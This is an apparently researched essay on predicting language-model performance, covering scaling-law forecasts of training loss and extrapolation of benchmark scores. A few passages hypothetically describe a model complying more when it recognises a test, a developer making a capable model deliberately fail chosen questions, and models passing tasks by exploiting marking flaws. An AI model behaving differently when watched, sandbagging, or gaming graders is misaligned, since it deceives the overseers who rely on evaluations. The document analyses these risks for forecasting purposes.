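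Later work has extended the method. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same grades to train assessors that predict failure before a model answers. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) recalibrates the levels by using people's test results to estimate what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly. Neither paper is a replication, and the evidence for the method would be more convincing if an independent team repeated the prediction test with current models and questions written after the rubrics.

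In a side experiment, *General Scales* trained a single assessor on the results of all 15 models, telling it only which model each result came from. It had 15 times as much data as each separate assessor but predicted no better, with an AUROC of 0.838 on familiar kinds of question. Once a forecaster has thousands of results from a system, results from other systems seem to add very little.

How well an assessor can predict a model whose results it wasn't trained on is still an open question. Researchers could train an assessor on 14 of the models, describe the fifteenth by its size and type of training, and measure how well the assessor predicts that model's answers. Comparing this score with that of an assessor trained on the fifteenth model's own results, using the same questions and marking, would show how much worse predictions are without access to the system. The single assessor can't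 be used for this because it identifies models by name, and a name gives it no information about a model missing from its training data.

### When a system's record misleads

People who judge a chatbot by trying it out are much worse at predicting its performance than these assessors. Besides the GPT-4 finding mentioned earlier, *General Scales* cites a study by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), who found that people overestimate how well language models will do after seeing some of their answers, particularly with larger models and high stakes. It also cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made users more confident in an answer whether or not it was correct.

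People have some relevant knowledge but can fail to use it well. Zhou and colleagues describe research in which people's ratings of a question's difficulty predicted language models' performance well, yet people made poor use of difficulty when they had to spot wrong answers. A simple statistical program may therefore predict better than an attentive user from the same record.

A record also depends on how the testers ran the system. *General Scales* gave most models up to 2,000 tokens for an answer but gave reasoning models about 16,000, and it ran o1 at its lowest reasoning effort. Two older models often repeated the question instead of answering it, because nobody had trained them to follow instructions. A user who runs a model with other settings may therefore get quite different results.

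The *harness*, the program that passes tasks to a model and carries out its actions, can also affect performance. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles with a standard harness and 90% with one that better manages the text available to the model as it works. A forecaster who knew the first result exactly but assumed that the harness made no difference would underestimate the second by 30 percentage points, even though the system being predicted already exists.

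The same behaviour can produce different scores under different counting rules. Suppose a model solves 60 out of 100 tasks properly, fails 20, and passes the other 20 by exploiting a flaw in the marking program. Its score is 80% if the testers count those 20 as successes, 60% if they count them as failures, and 75% if they leave them out. A forecast of the model's score is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the rule. These differences come from the rule, so they don't show that the model's behaviour is hard to predict.

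A more worrying problem is that a model might behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model follows a safety rule in 99% of cases when it recognises a test and in 90% of cases otherwise. After a thousand recognisable tests, a forecaster would expect about 99% compliance, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, but the rate in normal use would be 9 points lower. More tests of the same kind would reduce the standard error without correcting the 9-point error.

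A developer could cause a similar problem on purpose. *General Scales* warns that a malicious company could use the published rubrics to choose which questions its model should fail, giving a capable model the believable profile of a weak one. A model that memorised the test questions in training may instead look more capable than it is, which is one reason for the rubric on unusual tasks.

### The same problems in future systems

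These difficulties also affect forecasts about future models, because such forecasts usually start from the test results of present ones, which depend on the harness, the scoring rule and any special behaviour during tests. If every generation of models did 5 points better in tests than in use, a forecaster who predicted the next generation's test score correctly would still overestimate its performance in use by 5 points. If the gap grew with each generation, the trend in test scores would become increasingly misleading.

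When a system already exists, people can look for these errors. Testers can try another harness, rescore old transcripts under a new rule, or compare test results with records of ordinary use. Someone forecasting a model that will appear in two years can fix the scoring rule in advance, but can't check whether the model will find a way to pass that the rule's writers didn't anticipate. They may not be able to specify the harness either, since developers often improve it together with the model. They could limit the forecast to today's standard harness, but it may then be a poor guide to what the model can do with the tools people actually give it.

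## Predicting the training loss of a model with a known specification

Training loss largely avoids the problems with harnesses and marking schemes, because the training program computes it directly from text. Researchers can probably forecast it better than any other property of a language model that hasn't been trained yet. If they know the training recipe and can train small models with it, they can sometimes predict the final loss of a far larger model to within a fraction of a percent. They can do this before anyone can sample the larger model, so it is the strongest counterexample to the claim that hypothetical systems are hard to predict.

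### The loss formula

Suppose a developer could train a model with unlimited parameters on unlimited text. It would still make errors, because the words so far don't fully determine the next one. Call the loss that remains $E$. A real model has only $N$ parameters, too few to capture every pattern in text, and this adds to its loss. It has also trained on only $D$ tokens, too few to learn every pattern reliably, which adds some more. If these two additions are independent, and each shrinks by a constant proportion whenever its resource grows tenfold, the loss is

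$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares model size to a telescope's aperture and the amount of data to its exposure time. Increasing either brings out finer detail, but neither can fully replace the other in the formula, because extra data reduces only the data term and leaves $A/N^{\alpha}$ unchanged.

To find the five constants, researchers train many small models with different values of $N$ and $D$, record the final losses, and choose the constants that fit them best. They then put a larger $N$ and $D$ into the formula to predict the loss of a larger run. That run takes about $6ND$ FLOP, or six operations per parameter per token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and working out the corrections to the parameters takes about four more operations.

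The best-known constants come from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 models with up to about 16 billion parameters. They then built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, at a cost of about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. With their published constants, the formula gives

$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94.$$

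The formula also gives a predicted loss for different ways of using ten times the compute. Using ten times as many parameters with the same text would lower Chinchilla's predicted loss to 1.89. Using ten times as much text with the same number of parameters would lower it to 1.86, as would increasing both by a factor of about 3.2.

### Two fits to the same experiments

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked these constants for the research institute Epoch AI in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed part of DeepMind's data from a published chart by converting each dot's colour back into a loss with a precision of about 0.01. In their fit to 240 of these points, $E$ is 1.8172. The parameter term has $A = 482.01$ and $\alpha = 0.3478$, and the data term has $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

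Some of these constants look very different from DeepMind's, but the two formulas give the same loss for a model well inside the range of the original experiments:

| Model | DeepMind's fit | Epoch's fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |

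The DeepMind column uses more precise constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues found in comments in the source file of the DeepMind paper. Rounding them for publication moved Chinchilla's predicted loss from 1.92 to 1.94. In the last row, DeepMind's fit predicts a loss below 1.8172, the lowest loss any model could reach according to Epoch's fit.

The fits also give different advice about how to spend a fixed amount of compute. A developer who adds 1% more parameters has to use about 1% less text, and the best balance is where the gain and the loss cancel:

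$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

For Chinchilla's size and data, Epoch's fit gives 0.028 on both sides, so the balance between the two was about right. DeepMind's fit gives 0.029 on the left and 0.041 on the right, so a smaller model trained on more text would have been better. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that DeepMind's fit implies an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20, the ratio its two other methods supported.

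The cause was a mistake in the fitting program, which averaged the errors over the training runs instead of summing them. The smaller numbers made it stop too early. Its estimates also barely changed when the researchers refitted the formula to resampled data to measure their uncertainty. They therefore reported an interval so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found that DeepMind's main advice about balancing parameters and data held up well under changes to the analysis.

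### Forecasts registered before the result

OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller runs, but it published the forecast together with the result. In 2026 Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, registered its forecasts in advance, which makes them better evidence.

Marin's Delphi suite is a ladder of models that follow one recipe. For each of several compute budgets, starting at $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, the team trained models of different sizes to see which gave the lowest loss. The larger models at each budget were trained on less text, so that all of them used the same amount of compute. One model near the top of the ladder had 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on 7 billion tokens, using $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. The team then forecast the loss of a run with $10^{23}$ FLOP. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*,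 the description published with that smaller model, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run.

The largest budget on the ladder was about 100 times the smallest, so the forecast extrapolated across a wider range of budgets than the fitted models covered.

Marin's *About Delphi* says the large model has just under 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens, or about 25 per parameter. The rule of six gives $9.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, close to the stated budget. All the models share an architecture and a fixed mixture of web pages, code and mathematical text, and the recipe sets the other choices by formula. For example, it multiplies the learning rate by $(T_0/T)^{0.3}$, where $T$ is the number of training tokens and $T_0$ is 2.5 billion. This factor is about 0.73 for the run with 7 billion tokens and 0.19 for the one with 628 billion.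 The team therefore did not have to guess a learning rate for a model that was too expensive to train twice. The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, also keeps the overall size of most groups of parameters constant, so the team had one fewer setting to tune.

The team that made the forecast also reported the result, and a single accurate forecast at the largest scale could be partly luck. But Marin has released the models, the recipe and the data behind its charts, including held-out runs at $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP and repeats with different random seeds, so others can check how much the final loss varies by chance.

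In the spring of 2026, Marin registered another forecast, for a *mixture-of-experts* model, which has many groups of parameters but uses only a few of them for each token. This model has 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time, and its compute budget was again $10^{23}$ FLOP. Applying the rule of six to the active parameters gives about a trillion training tokens. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the registered loss as 2.252, and the finished model's loss was lower.

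A lower loss than expected is good for the developers, but it is still a forecasting error, and the size of the error matters more than its direction. Developers who publish a forecast about their own run may also treat it as a target and improve the recipe along the way, in which case the model they finish is not quite the one they made the forecast about.

Physicists have run a similar test on a different kind of data. When particles collide at high energy, they can produce narrow sprays of other particles, called jets. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, trained models to sort simulated jets into 210 classes, so their loss measures errors about classes, not about the next token. They fitted the usual formula to 136 points, each the best of several runs, with no more than $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. After that they trained five larger models, the largest with 113 times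 as much compute:

| Parameters | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

The average absolute error was 0.26%. The forecasts were accurate even though the larger models trained for about 2.8 passes through the data and the small ones for less than one.

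The predictions were also accurate even though the small models barely constrained the constant $E$, the limit that the loss approaches. The fit put $E$ at practically zero, but Uslu and colleagues found that any value up to about 0.2 matched the small models about equally well. A forecaster can apparently be wrong about this limit and still predict well a hundredfold beyond the data, provided that the other constants compensate for the error over that range. This won't work indefinitely, because the loss will eventually flatten out near the true limit.

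### Why loss can be extrapolated

Loss is an average over a huge number of predictions. If a model's loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 3 and the tokens are independent, the average over 10 million of them has a standard error of about 0.001. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the true figure is higher, but the random choice of test text still has little effect on the average. The model may suddenly learn to multiply, or may never learn some obscure fact, but each of these affects few tokens, so the average can fall smoothly.

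The curve's shape needs a separate explanation. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a theory based on a simplified model of learning. In many kinds of data, a few patterns account for much of the variation, and the strength of the rest falls off as a power law. In this model, the error left after learning then also falls as a power law as the number of examples or parameters grows. Real language models are more complicated, so the theory makes the formula more plausible but doesn't guarantee that it will hold at the next scale.

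The models must also differ only in ways that the formula includes. Delphi meets this condition by using a fixed recipe. If the small models had used one mixture of text and the large model another, $N$ and $D$ could not have accounted for the difference.

Good hyperparameters matter at least as much. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size and kept the best, they could see no scaling law. With 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably, with 64 the law was clear but the estimate was imprecise, and the estimate became accurate only with 256. Letting the learning rate fall during training also reduced the squared error of the predictions by 98%.

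Small models are particularly sensitive to these choices. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With four random tries, the chance of finding at least one such combination is $1 - 0.921^4$, or about 28%, for the small model and 73% for the larger one. A margin of 0.1 bits is also generous for fitting a scaling law. If forecasters tune the small models badly, those models will look worse than they should. The curve will then seem to fall faster than it does, and the predicted loss for the large model will tend to be too low.

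### What makes the forecasts fail

Kaplan and colleagues made the most influential early mistake of this kind in 2020, when they concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than data. As a result, developers trained several large models on too little text, until the DeepMind study found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues recount that later research traced the disagreement to tuning, the learning-rate schedule and the way each team counted parameters, all of which matter most for small models.

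New data can make the old constants useless. The exponent for data was about 0.28 in the published DeepMind fit but 0.06 for the jets, so ten times as much data cuts the data term by nearly half for text and by only 13% for jets. If the physicists had used DeepMind's constants, they would have got both the loss and the best model size badly wrong. Switching from one collection of web pages to another is less drastic, but the loss still depends on the text used to measure it and on how the program divides that text into tokens, so Marin's 2.252 and Chinchilla's 1.94 aren't directly comparable.

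Running out of fresh text causes a different problem. When Kim, Kotha and colleagues kept the amount of text fixed in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, making the model larger or repeating the text more often eventually led to overfitting, where a model learns details of its training text that don't help with new text. The formula doesn't account for this, because in it more parameters always lower the loss. They restored a smooth power law by raising weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero, to 30 times the usual level. That law held for the new recipe, and nobody could have found its constants by fitting results from the old recipe.

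Architecture has a similar effect. The usual formula has no term for the number of experts in a mixture-of-experts model, for instance, so forecasters have to extend it or fit it to small models of the same design. Even an unchanged design may train less smoothly at a larger size. When Marin scaled an earlier recipe from 8 to 32 billion parameters, the loss jumped suddenly far more often, though training otherwise went as expected for about 70,000 steps.

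Sometimes the training recipe is fine but the formula for predicting loss is slightly wrong. *Skaling* (2026) found that the usual formula's errors were about three times as large for models far outside the fitted range as for models inside it, and more than six times as large on another set of runs. Fitting the formula to a sparser selection of models quadrupled the errors far outside the range. This supports the premise that forecasts get worse beyond the fitted systems, even for training loss, where extrapolation works best.

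The largest of the small runs are valuable for this reason. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, which applies the method to a later stage of training, lets readers remove these runs from the fit. As they do, the predictions for the held-out models get worse and eventually collapse. Forecasters' error bars may also understate the danger. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, found that standard confidence intervals were too narrow beyond the fitted range because they are calculated as if the formula were exactly right.

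### How small is an error of 0.2%?

Stating a forecast's error as a percentage of the total loss can make the forecast look more accurate than it is, because much of that loss is fixed. The five jet models' measured losses differ by only 3.5% from highest to lowest. Guessing their average, 0.769, for every model would have given a mean error of 0.94%, so a forecast "within one percent" would not be impressive by itself. The actual mean error was 0.26%, which is much better but still about 7% of the gap between the highest and lowest losses.

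The Delphi forecast looks better on this measure. Epoch's formula is only a rough guide here because the data and tokens differ, but if Delphi's losses followed it, the best loss would fall from about 2.42 at $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP to 2.03 at $10^{23}$. An error of 0.2% would be 0.004, or about 1% of the improvement. A forecast of no improvement would have been off by 19%.

Testing the finished model would still be more accurate. In the example with 10 million tokens, the standard error was about 0.05% of the loss, which was 2. So a forecast of loss may be a little less reliable when the system doesn't exist, as Zhou and colleagues claimed. But the forecaster gives up very little accuracy in absolute terms, and far less than someone who must predict an unfamiliar agent's success at a navigation task without seeing its record.

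Whether the remaining error matters depends on the decision, and compute is a useful way to measure it. If the developer always balances parameters and data well, the part of the loss above $E$ falls in proportion to $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, where $C$ is training compute. The exponent is about −0.18 in Epoch's fit. At Chinchilla's scale, only 0.157 of the predicted loss of 1.97 is above $E$, so small changes in loss are expensive:

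| Reduction in Chinchilla's loss | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.15 times as much |
| 1% | 2.1 times as much |
| 2.7% (the gap between the two fits) | 10 times as much |

An error of 0.2% is therefore tolerable for someone planning a budget, but an error of 1% could mean that the cost is twice what they planned. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found even larger differences when they extrapolated 300 times beyond the largest run in each of four published ladders, including Delphi's. They first fitted the usual formula with the standard method, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. Estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits.

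Part of that range comes from poor fitting, which better software would eliminate. The standard method's errors were 2% to 180% above the minimum. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of about 75. These are the extremes of what the data allow, and a typical forecast may well be much closer, as Marin's was.

Errors of this size can also change which recipe looks best. Lourie and colleagues compared two placements for a transformer's normalization layers, which keep its internal values at a stable scale. Placing them before each main block gave lower losses at the sizes they tested. When they extrapolated to larger sizes, the other placement seemed to eventually give lower losses if each design had its own value of $E$, but not if both had the same value.

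## Why loss does not settle what a model can do

Marin forecast the loss of its largest Delphi model to within 0.2%, but forecasting what that model can do is much harder. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 256 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, and it got 25.9% right. The paper also fitted a standard curve of accuracy against training compute to the smaller Delphi models. When the curve was fitted to models of up to $10^{20}$ FLOP, its forecast for the largest model was 13 percentage points too low. Adding models of up to $10^{22}$ FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points.

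Every Delphi model below $10^{22}$ FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%. From these scores, a forecaster can tell that the models are bad at the problems, but not how close they are to getting better. The loss keeps falling over the same range, so a forecaster could predict the loss and convert it into accuracy, but this conversion can be unreliable. Two models with the same loss can have quite different accuracy, and a small error in the predicted loss can become a large error in the predicted score.

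### From a probability to a right or wrong answer

The problem is easiest to see in multiple-choice benchmarks. Testers often compute the probability the model assigns to each offered answer as a continuation of the question and count the most probable one as its choice, without asking the model to write anything. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) follows this calculation step by step for five model families on twelve benchmarks.

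It starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. With the sign reversed, this is the model's loss on that answer. The testers turn the logarithm back into a probability, then divide by the total probability of the offered answers:

$$\text{share of the correct answer} = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p(\text{choice}_i)}.$$

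The model gets the mark if the correct answer has the largest share. Suppose the question is "Which planet has the hottest surface?" and two invented models give these probabilities:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Venus (correct) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Mercury | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Mars | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Jupiter | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| Share of the correct answer | 50% | 40% |
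| Result | Right | Wrong |

The larger model gives Venus twice the probability, so its loss on the correct answer is lower. But it gives even more to Mercury, perhaps because many people assume the planet nearest the sun is the hottest. A perfect forecast of the loss on "Venus" could still miss this, since that loss doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers.

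Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely each quantity follows training compute on individual questions. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a rank correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that more compute always gave a higher value. Converting the log-probability to a probability doesn't change the rank correlation. When the probabilities were restricted to the offered answers, the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 fell to 40%, and marking the answers right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The Brier score didn't help, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

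The drop at the last step is partly an artefact. If a question changes from wrong to right at a perfectly predictable model size, its score takes only two values, and its rank correlation with compute can't exceed about 0.87. The correlation is below 0.75 unless the change comes in the middle half of the models. But this can't explain the fall from 90% to 40%, because the share of the correct answer can take any value between 0 and 1.

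Schaeffer and colleagues argue that errors about single questions don't cancel out over a whole benchmark the way errors about single tokens do in the loss. Moving probability from Mars to Jupiter has no effect on the score, while moving the same amount to Mercury may turn a right answer into a wrong one, and the average probability of wrong answers doesn't determine how often this happens. A benchmark score can still rise smoothly when nobody can predict which questions the next model will get right, as long as the numbers of questions gained and lost change steadily.

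### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study. For 18 of them (39%), accuracy plotted against a simple transformation of the loss stayed close to a straight line. On the other tasks, accuracy fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

The 39% depends on the formula, so it isn't the share of all tasks that anyone could predict. Accuracy that follows a clean S-shaped curve counts as irregular here, though an S-shaped formula might predict it well. The details of the experiment matter too. On Commonsense QA, accuracy rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean trend in another, which offered a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one set of models showed no trend, apparently because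 their losses were too similar.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the text used to measure loss can change which training data looks better. For one task, models trained on the RedPajama dataset reached a given accuracy sooner than models trained on the C4 dataset when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the order reversed. The link between loss and ability therefore depends on the text used to measure loss, so forecasters have to choose which loss to use.

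Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used a loss specific to each task, measured on its correct answers. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and made their forecasts in two steps. The first step used the usual formula to predict the task loss from model size and data, and the second converted this loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. They forecast two larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using less than 1% of the compute that went into training those two. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

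| Benchmark | Forecast | Actual | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3% | 51.6% | −0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 85.3% | 83.2% | +2.1 |
| PIQA | 82.1% | 83.0% | −0.9 |
| Social IQa | 59.9% | 61.6% | −1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 74.1% | +3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9% | 48.6% | −3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.2% | 87.2% | −10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.7% | 63.8% | −11.1 |

Both steps contributed to the errors on the two ARC benchmarks. The first step predicted too high a loss, and the second predicted too low an accuracy even when the researchers entered the true loss. The researchers had left out two other benchmarks on which the small models showed no steady improvement, so the table probably makes the method look more accurate than a random selection of benchmarks would.

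Forecasts for the 13-billion-parameter model, extrapolated from small models, had an average error of 4.2 points. Assuming that it would get the same scores as the finished 7-billion-parameter model would have given an average error of only about 1.8 points. However, that method requires far more compute, since training the 7-billion-parameter model took about 40% as much as training the larger one.

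Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They skip the loss and predict accuracy $Q$ directly from training compute $C$, keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed at 20:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.3, ten times as much compute halves the left side, so the new accuracy is the square root of the old one. Starting from 6%, accuracy would rise to 25%, 50%, 71% and 84% with successive tenfold increases. With only two constants, the formula can therefore describe accuracy that rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. For multiple-choice tasks, accuracy is first rescaled so that random guessing counts as zero.

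They fitted the direct formula to runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and predicted held-out runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. A more flexible formula did slightly worse, at 2.5 points. In a separate comparison, the direct formula's average error was 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. The two-step curves often fit the small models better, but the second step, which converts predicted loss into accuracy, magnified errors in the loss.

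Bhagia and colleagues had found that forecasting in two steps worked better than forecasting in one for MMLU and HellaSwag, so the best method is not settled. But their forecast was harder, because their larger target model used about 200 times as much compute as the largest of the small models, and both targets trained on far more text per parameter than any of the small ones.

The optimistic and pessimistic papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. Applied to the Delphi models' GSM8K scores, that rule would exclude every model below $10^{22}$ FLOP, which is most of them. Judging by the ratio of the absolute to the relative error, the Krajewski team's own models seem to have reached about 58% on GSM8K with less than half the compute of the largest Delphi model. A tenth of the team's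 training text came from a collection of mathematical reasoning. When the team used only web pages from C4, its models did no better than chance on mathematics and code. So the formula can work well once models pass a certain score, but the compute needed to reach that score depends on the training recipe.

OpenAI reported an early success of this kind in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company said it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. According to Krajewski and colleagues, one of these aspects was the average logarithm of the success rate on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, although success on individual problems sometimes fell as models grew. This result shows that a long extrapolation can work for one benchmark, but OpenAI chose which results to publish.

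### Predicting the rest of a run from its beginning

Forecasters can also wait until a training run is under way and use its early results. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to predict how a language model's accuracy will change during the rest of its training. The network's inputs are the accuracies from the first 20% of the run and the probabilities that the language model gives to 256,000 separate tokens. Averaging these probabilities into one loss would hide, for instance, whether the model predicts all the text fairly well or some of it very well and the rest badly.

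Across 66 tasks, the network's mean error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for S-shaped curves that convert loss into accuracy. The curves did worse even though they used the true future loss instead of a forecast. The network also did better on model families it had not trained on, including one with a different kind of architecture. Its ranges were close to accurate, containing about 78% of the results when they should have contained 80%.

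Much of the gain seems to come from the run's early accuracies, not from the token probabilities. One version of the network was given only those accuracies, with no information about loss or probabilities. On ten standard benchmarks its average error was 2.1 points, compared with 1.8 for the full network, 3.6 for the curves and 5.5 for guessing the average of earlier runs. A short record of the model's behaviour was therefore more useful than perfect knowledge of its future loss. This supports the premise that samples matter, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to start the run, because the forecast is possible only after the developer has paid for a fifth of the training.

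### Sudden gains

Researchers call an ability *emergent* if small models show almost no sign of it and larger ones suddenly have it. Emergence is the worst case for extrapolation because forecasters can't predict the jump from the small models' scores. Researchers have long disputed whether the jump is real or results from how they score the ability.

The metric can certainly produce one. Imagine that a problem takes ten steps, that a model gets each step right with the same probability, and that a single mistake spoils the answer. If the steps are independent, the chance of a right answer is the tenth power of the chance for one step:

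| Success on each step | Success on the whole problem |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero and then jumps. In 2023, Schaeffer and two colleagues argued that many reported cases of emergence came from such choices of metric. Lourie and colleagues agree that a different metric sometimes removes the jump, but they cite later research in which some jumps persisted. Another group has claimed that abilities become predictable only once the training loss falls below a threshold.

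Even if the choice of metric explains a jump, people may still care about the quantity that jumps. A user with a ten-step problem wants the right answer, not nine correct steps. A forecaster could predict the success rate for one step and raise it to the tenth power, but this magnifies any error in the one-step forecast. If the forecast for one step is 95% and the true rate is 93%, the forecast for the whole problem is about 60% and the true rate is about 48%.

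Some apparent jumps come from testing too little. If a model solves one problem in a thousand and testers give it 256 problems once each, it has a 77% chance of solving none. With 64 attempts at each problem, they would expect about 16 successes and could see the rate beginning to rise. But extra attempts don't help if the few right answers are lucky guesses, which may be true of the 0.5% to 2% that Delphi's smaller models got right.

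Steep curves also make it harder to convert loss into accuracy. Suppose accuracy rises from 10% to 90% while the task loss falls by 0.2. When accuracy is around 26%, an error of 0.01 in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy by about 4 points. Van Adrichem and colleagues had this problem when they applied the two-step method to Delphi. Using only Delphi's small models, the method predicted almost no improvement and missed by 16 to 24 points. Marin had fitted the step from loss to accuracy with outside models, because they covered the range that its own small models had not reached. When van Adrichem and colleagues did the same, that step fitted well, but small errors in the predicted loss still led to poor forecasts. Using outside models is also an option only for developers whose planned model will be weaker than models already released.

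### Making the test easier

Van Adrichem and colleagues address this by helping the small models until their scores contain some information. They give a model a hint of adjustable strength, measure how accuracy depends on both the hint and the training compute, and work out what a larger model would score without a hint. They call the result a *hinted scaling law*.

They tried three kinds of hint. One shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. The third, *logit mixing*, uses a stronger model as a teacher. Before a language model chooses a token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Logit mixing adds a multiple of the teacher's scores to the model's own, so a larger multiple pulls the answer closer to what the teacher would write.

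In its simplest form, the law is

$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3),$$

where $C$ is now the base-10 logarithm of training compute, $H$ is the strength of the hint, with zero meaning no hint, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function used for the ability profiles earlier. The full version has three more constants, which let accuracy stay flat at first and level off below 100%. Hints and compute are interchangeable in this formula. If $\beta_1$ is 1.5 and $\beta_2$ is 6, a full hint ($H = 1$) is worth as much as four tenfold increases in compute. With a suitable $\beta_3$, the accuracies would be:

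| Training compute | No hint | Half hint | Full hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ FLOP | 0.1% | 2% | 27% |
| $10^{20}$ FLOP | 0.4% | 8% | 62% |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | 27% | 88% | 99% |

A forecaster who had only the first column for the two small models would struggle to tell these scores from noise. With the other columns, they could estimate both $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and then predict the 27% at the bottom of the first column, for a model with a thousand times as much compute.

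Delphi's real scores fit this pattern fairly well. Using logit mixing and models of at most $10^{20}$ FLOP, van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points. The two kinds of hint that need no teacher did less well on their own. Beyond a tenfold increase in compute, one gave forecasts that were much too low and the other much too high. The researchers therefore averaged them, though the two errors may not cancel on another ladder.

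They also tested the method on released families of models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, using AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Across all families and benchmarks, including Delphi, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard law. In one case, the standard law was fitted to only two small Qwen models and predicted a score close to 100% for the largest, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast missed by 3 points. But guessing zero would have missed by only 12, so part of the method's advantage comes from how poorly the standard law predicts when almost all the scores are near zero.

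That instability may also explain an apparent contradiction in how the Delphi results are described. The abstract says the standard law's forecast was too low, but a figure caption says the law "overshoots". The caption describes a fit to the three smallest models, while the abstract describes fits that include larger ones, so they could both be right. If so, adding a few larger models changed the direction of the error as well as its size.

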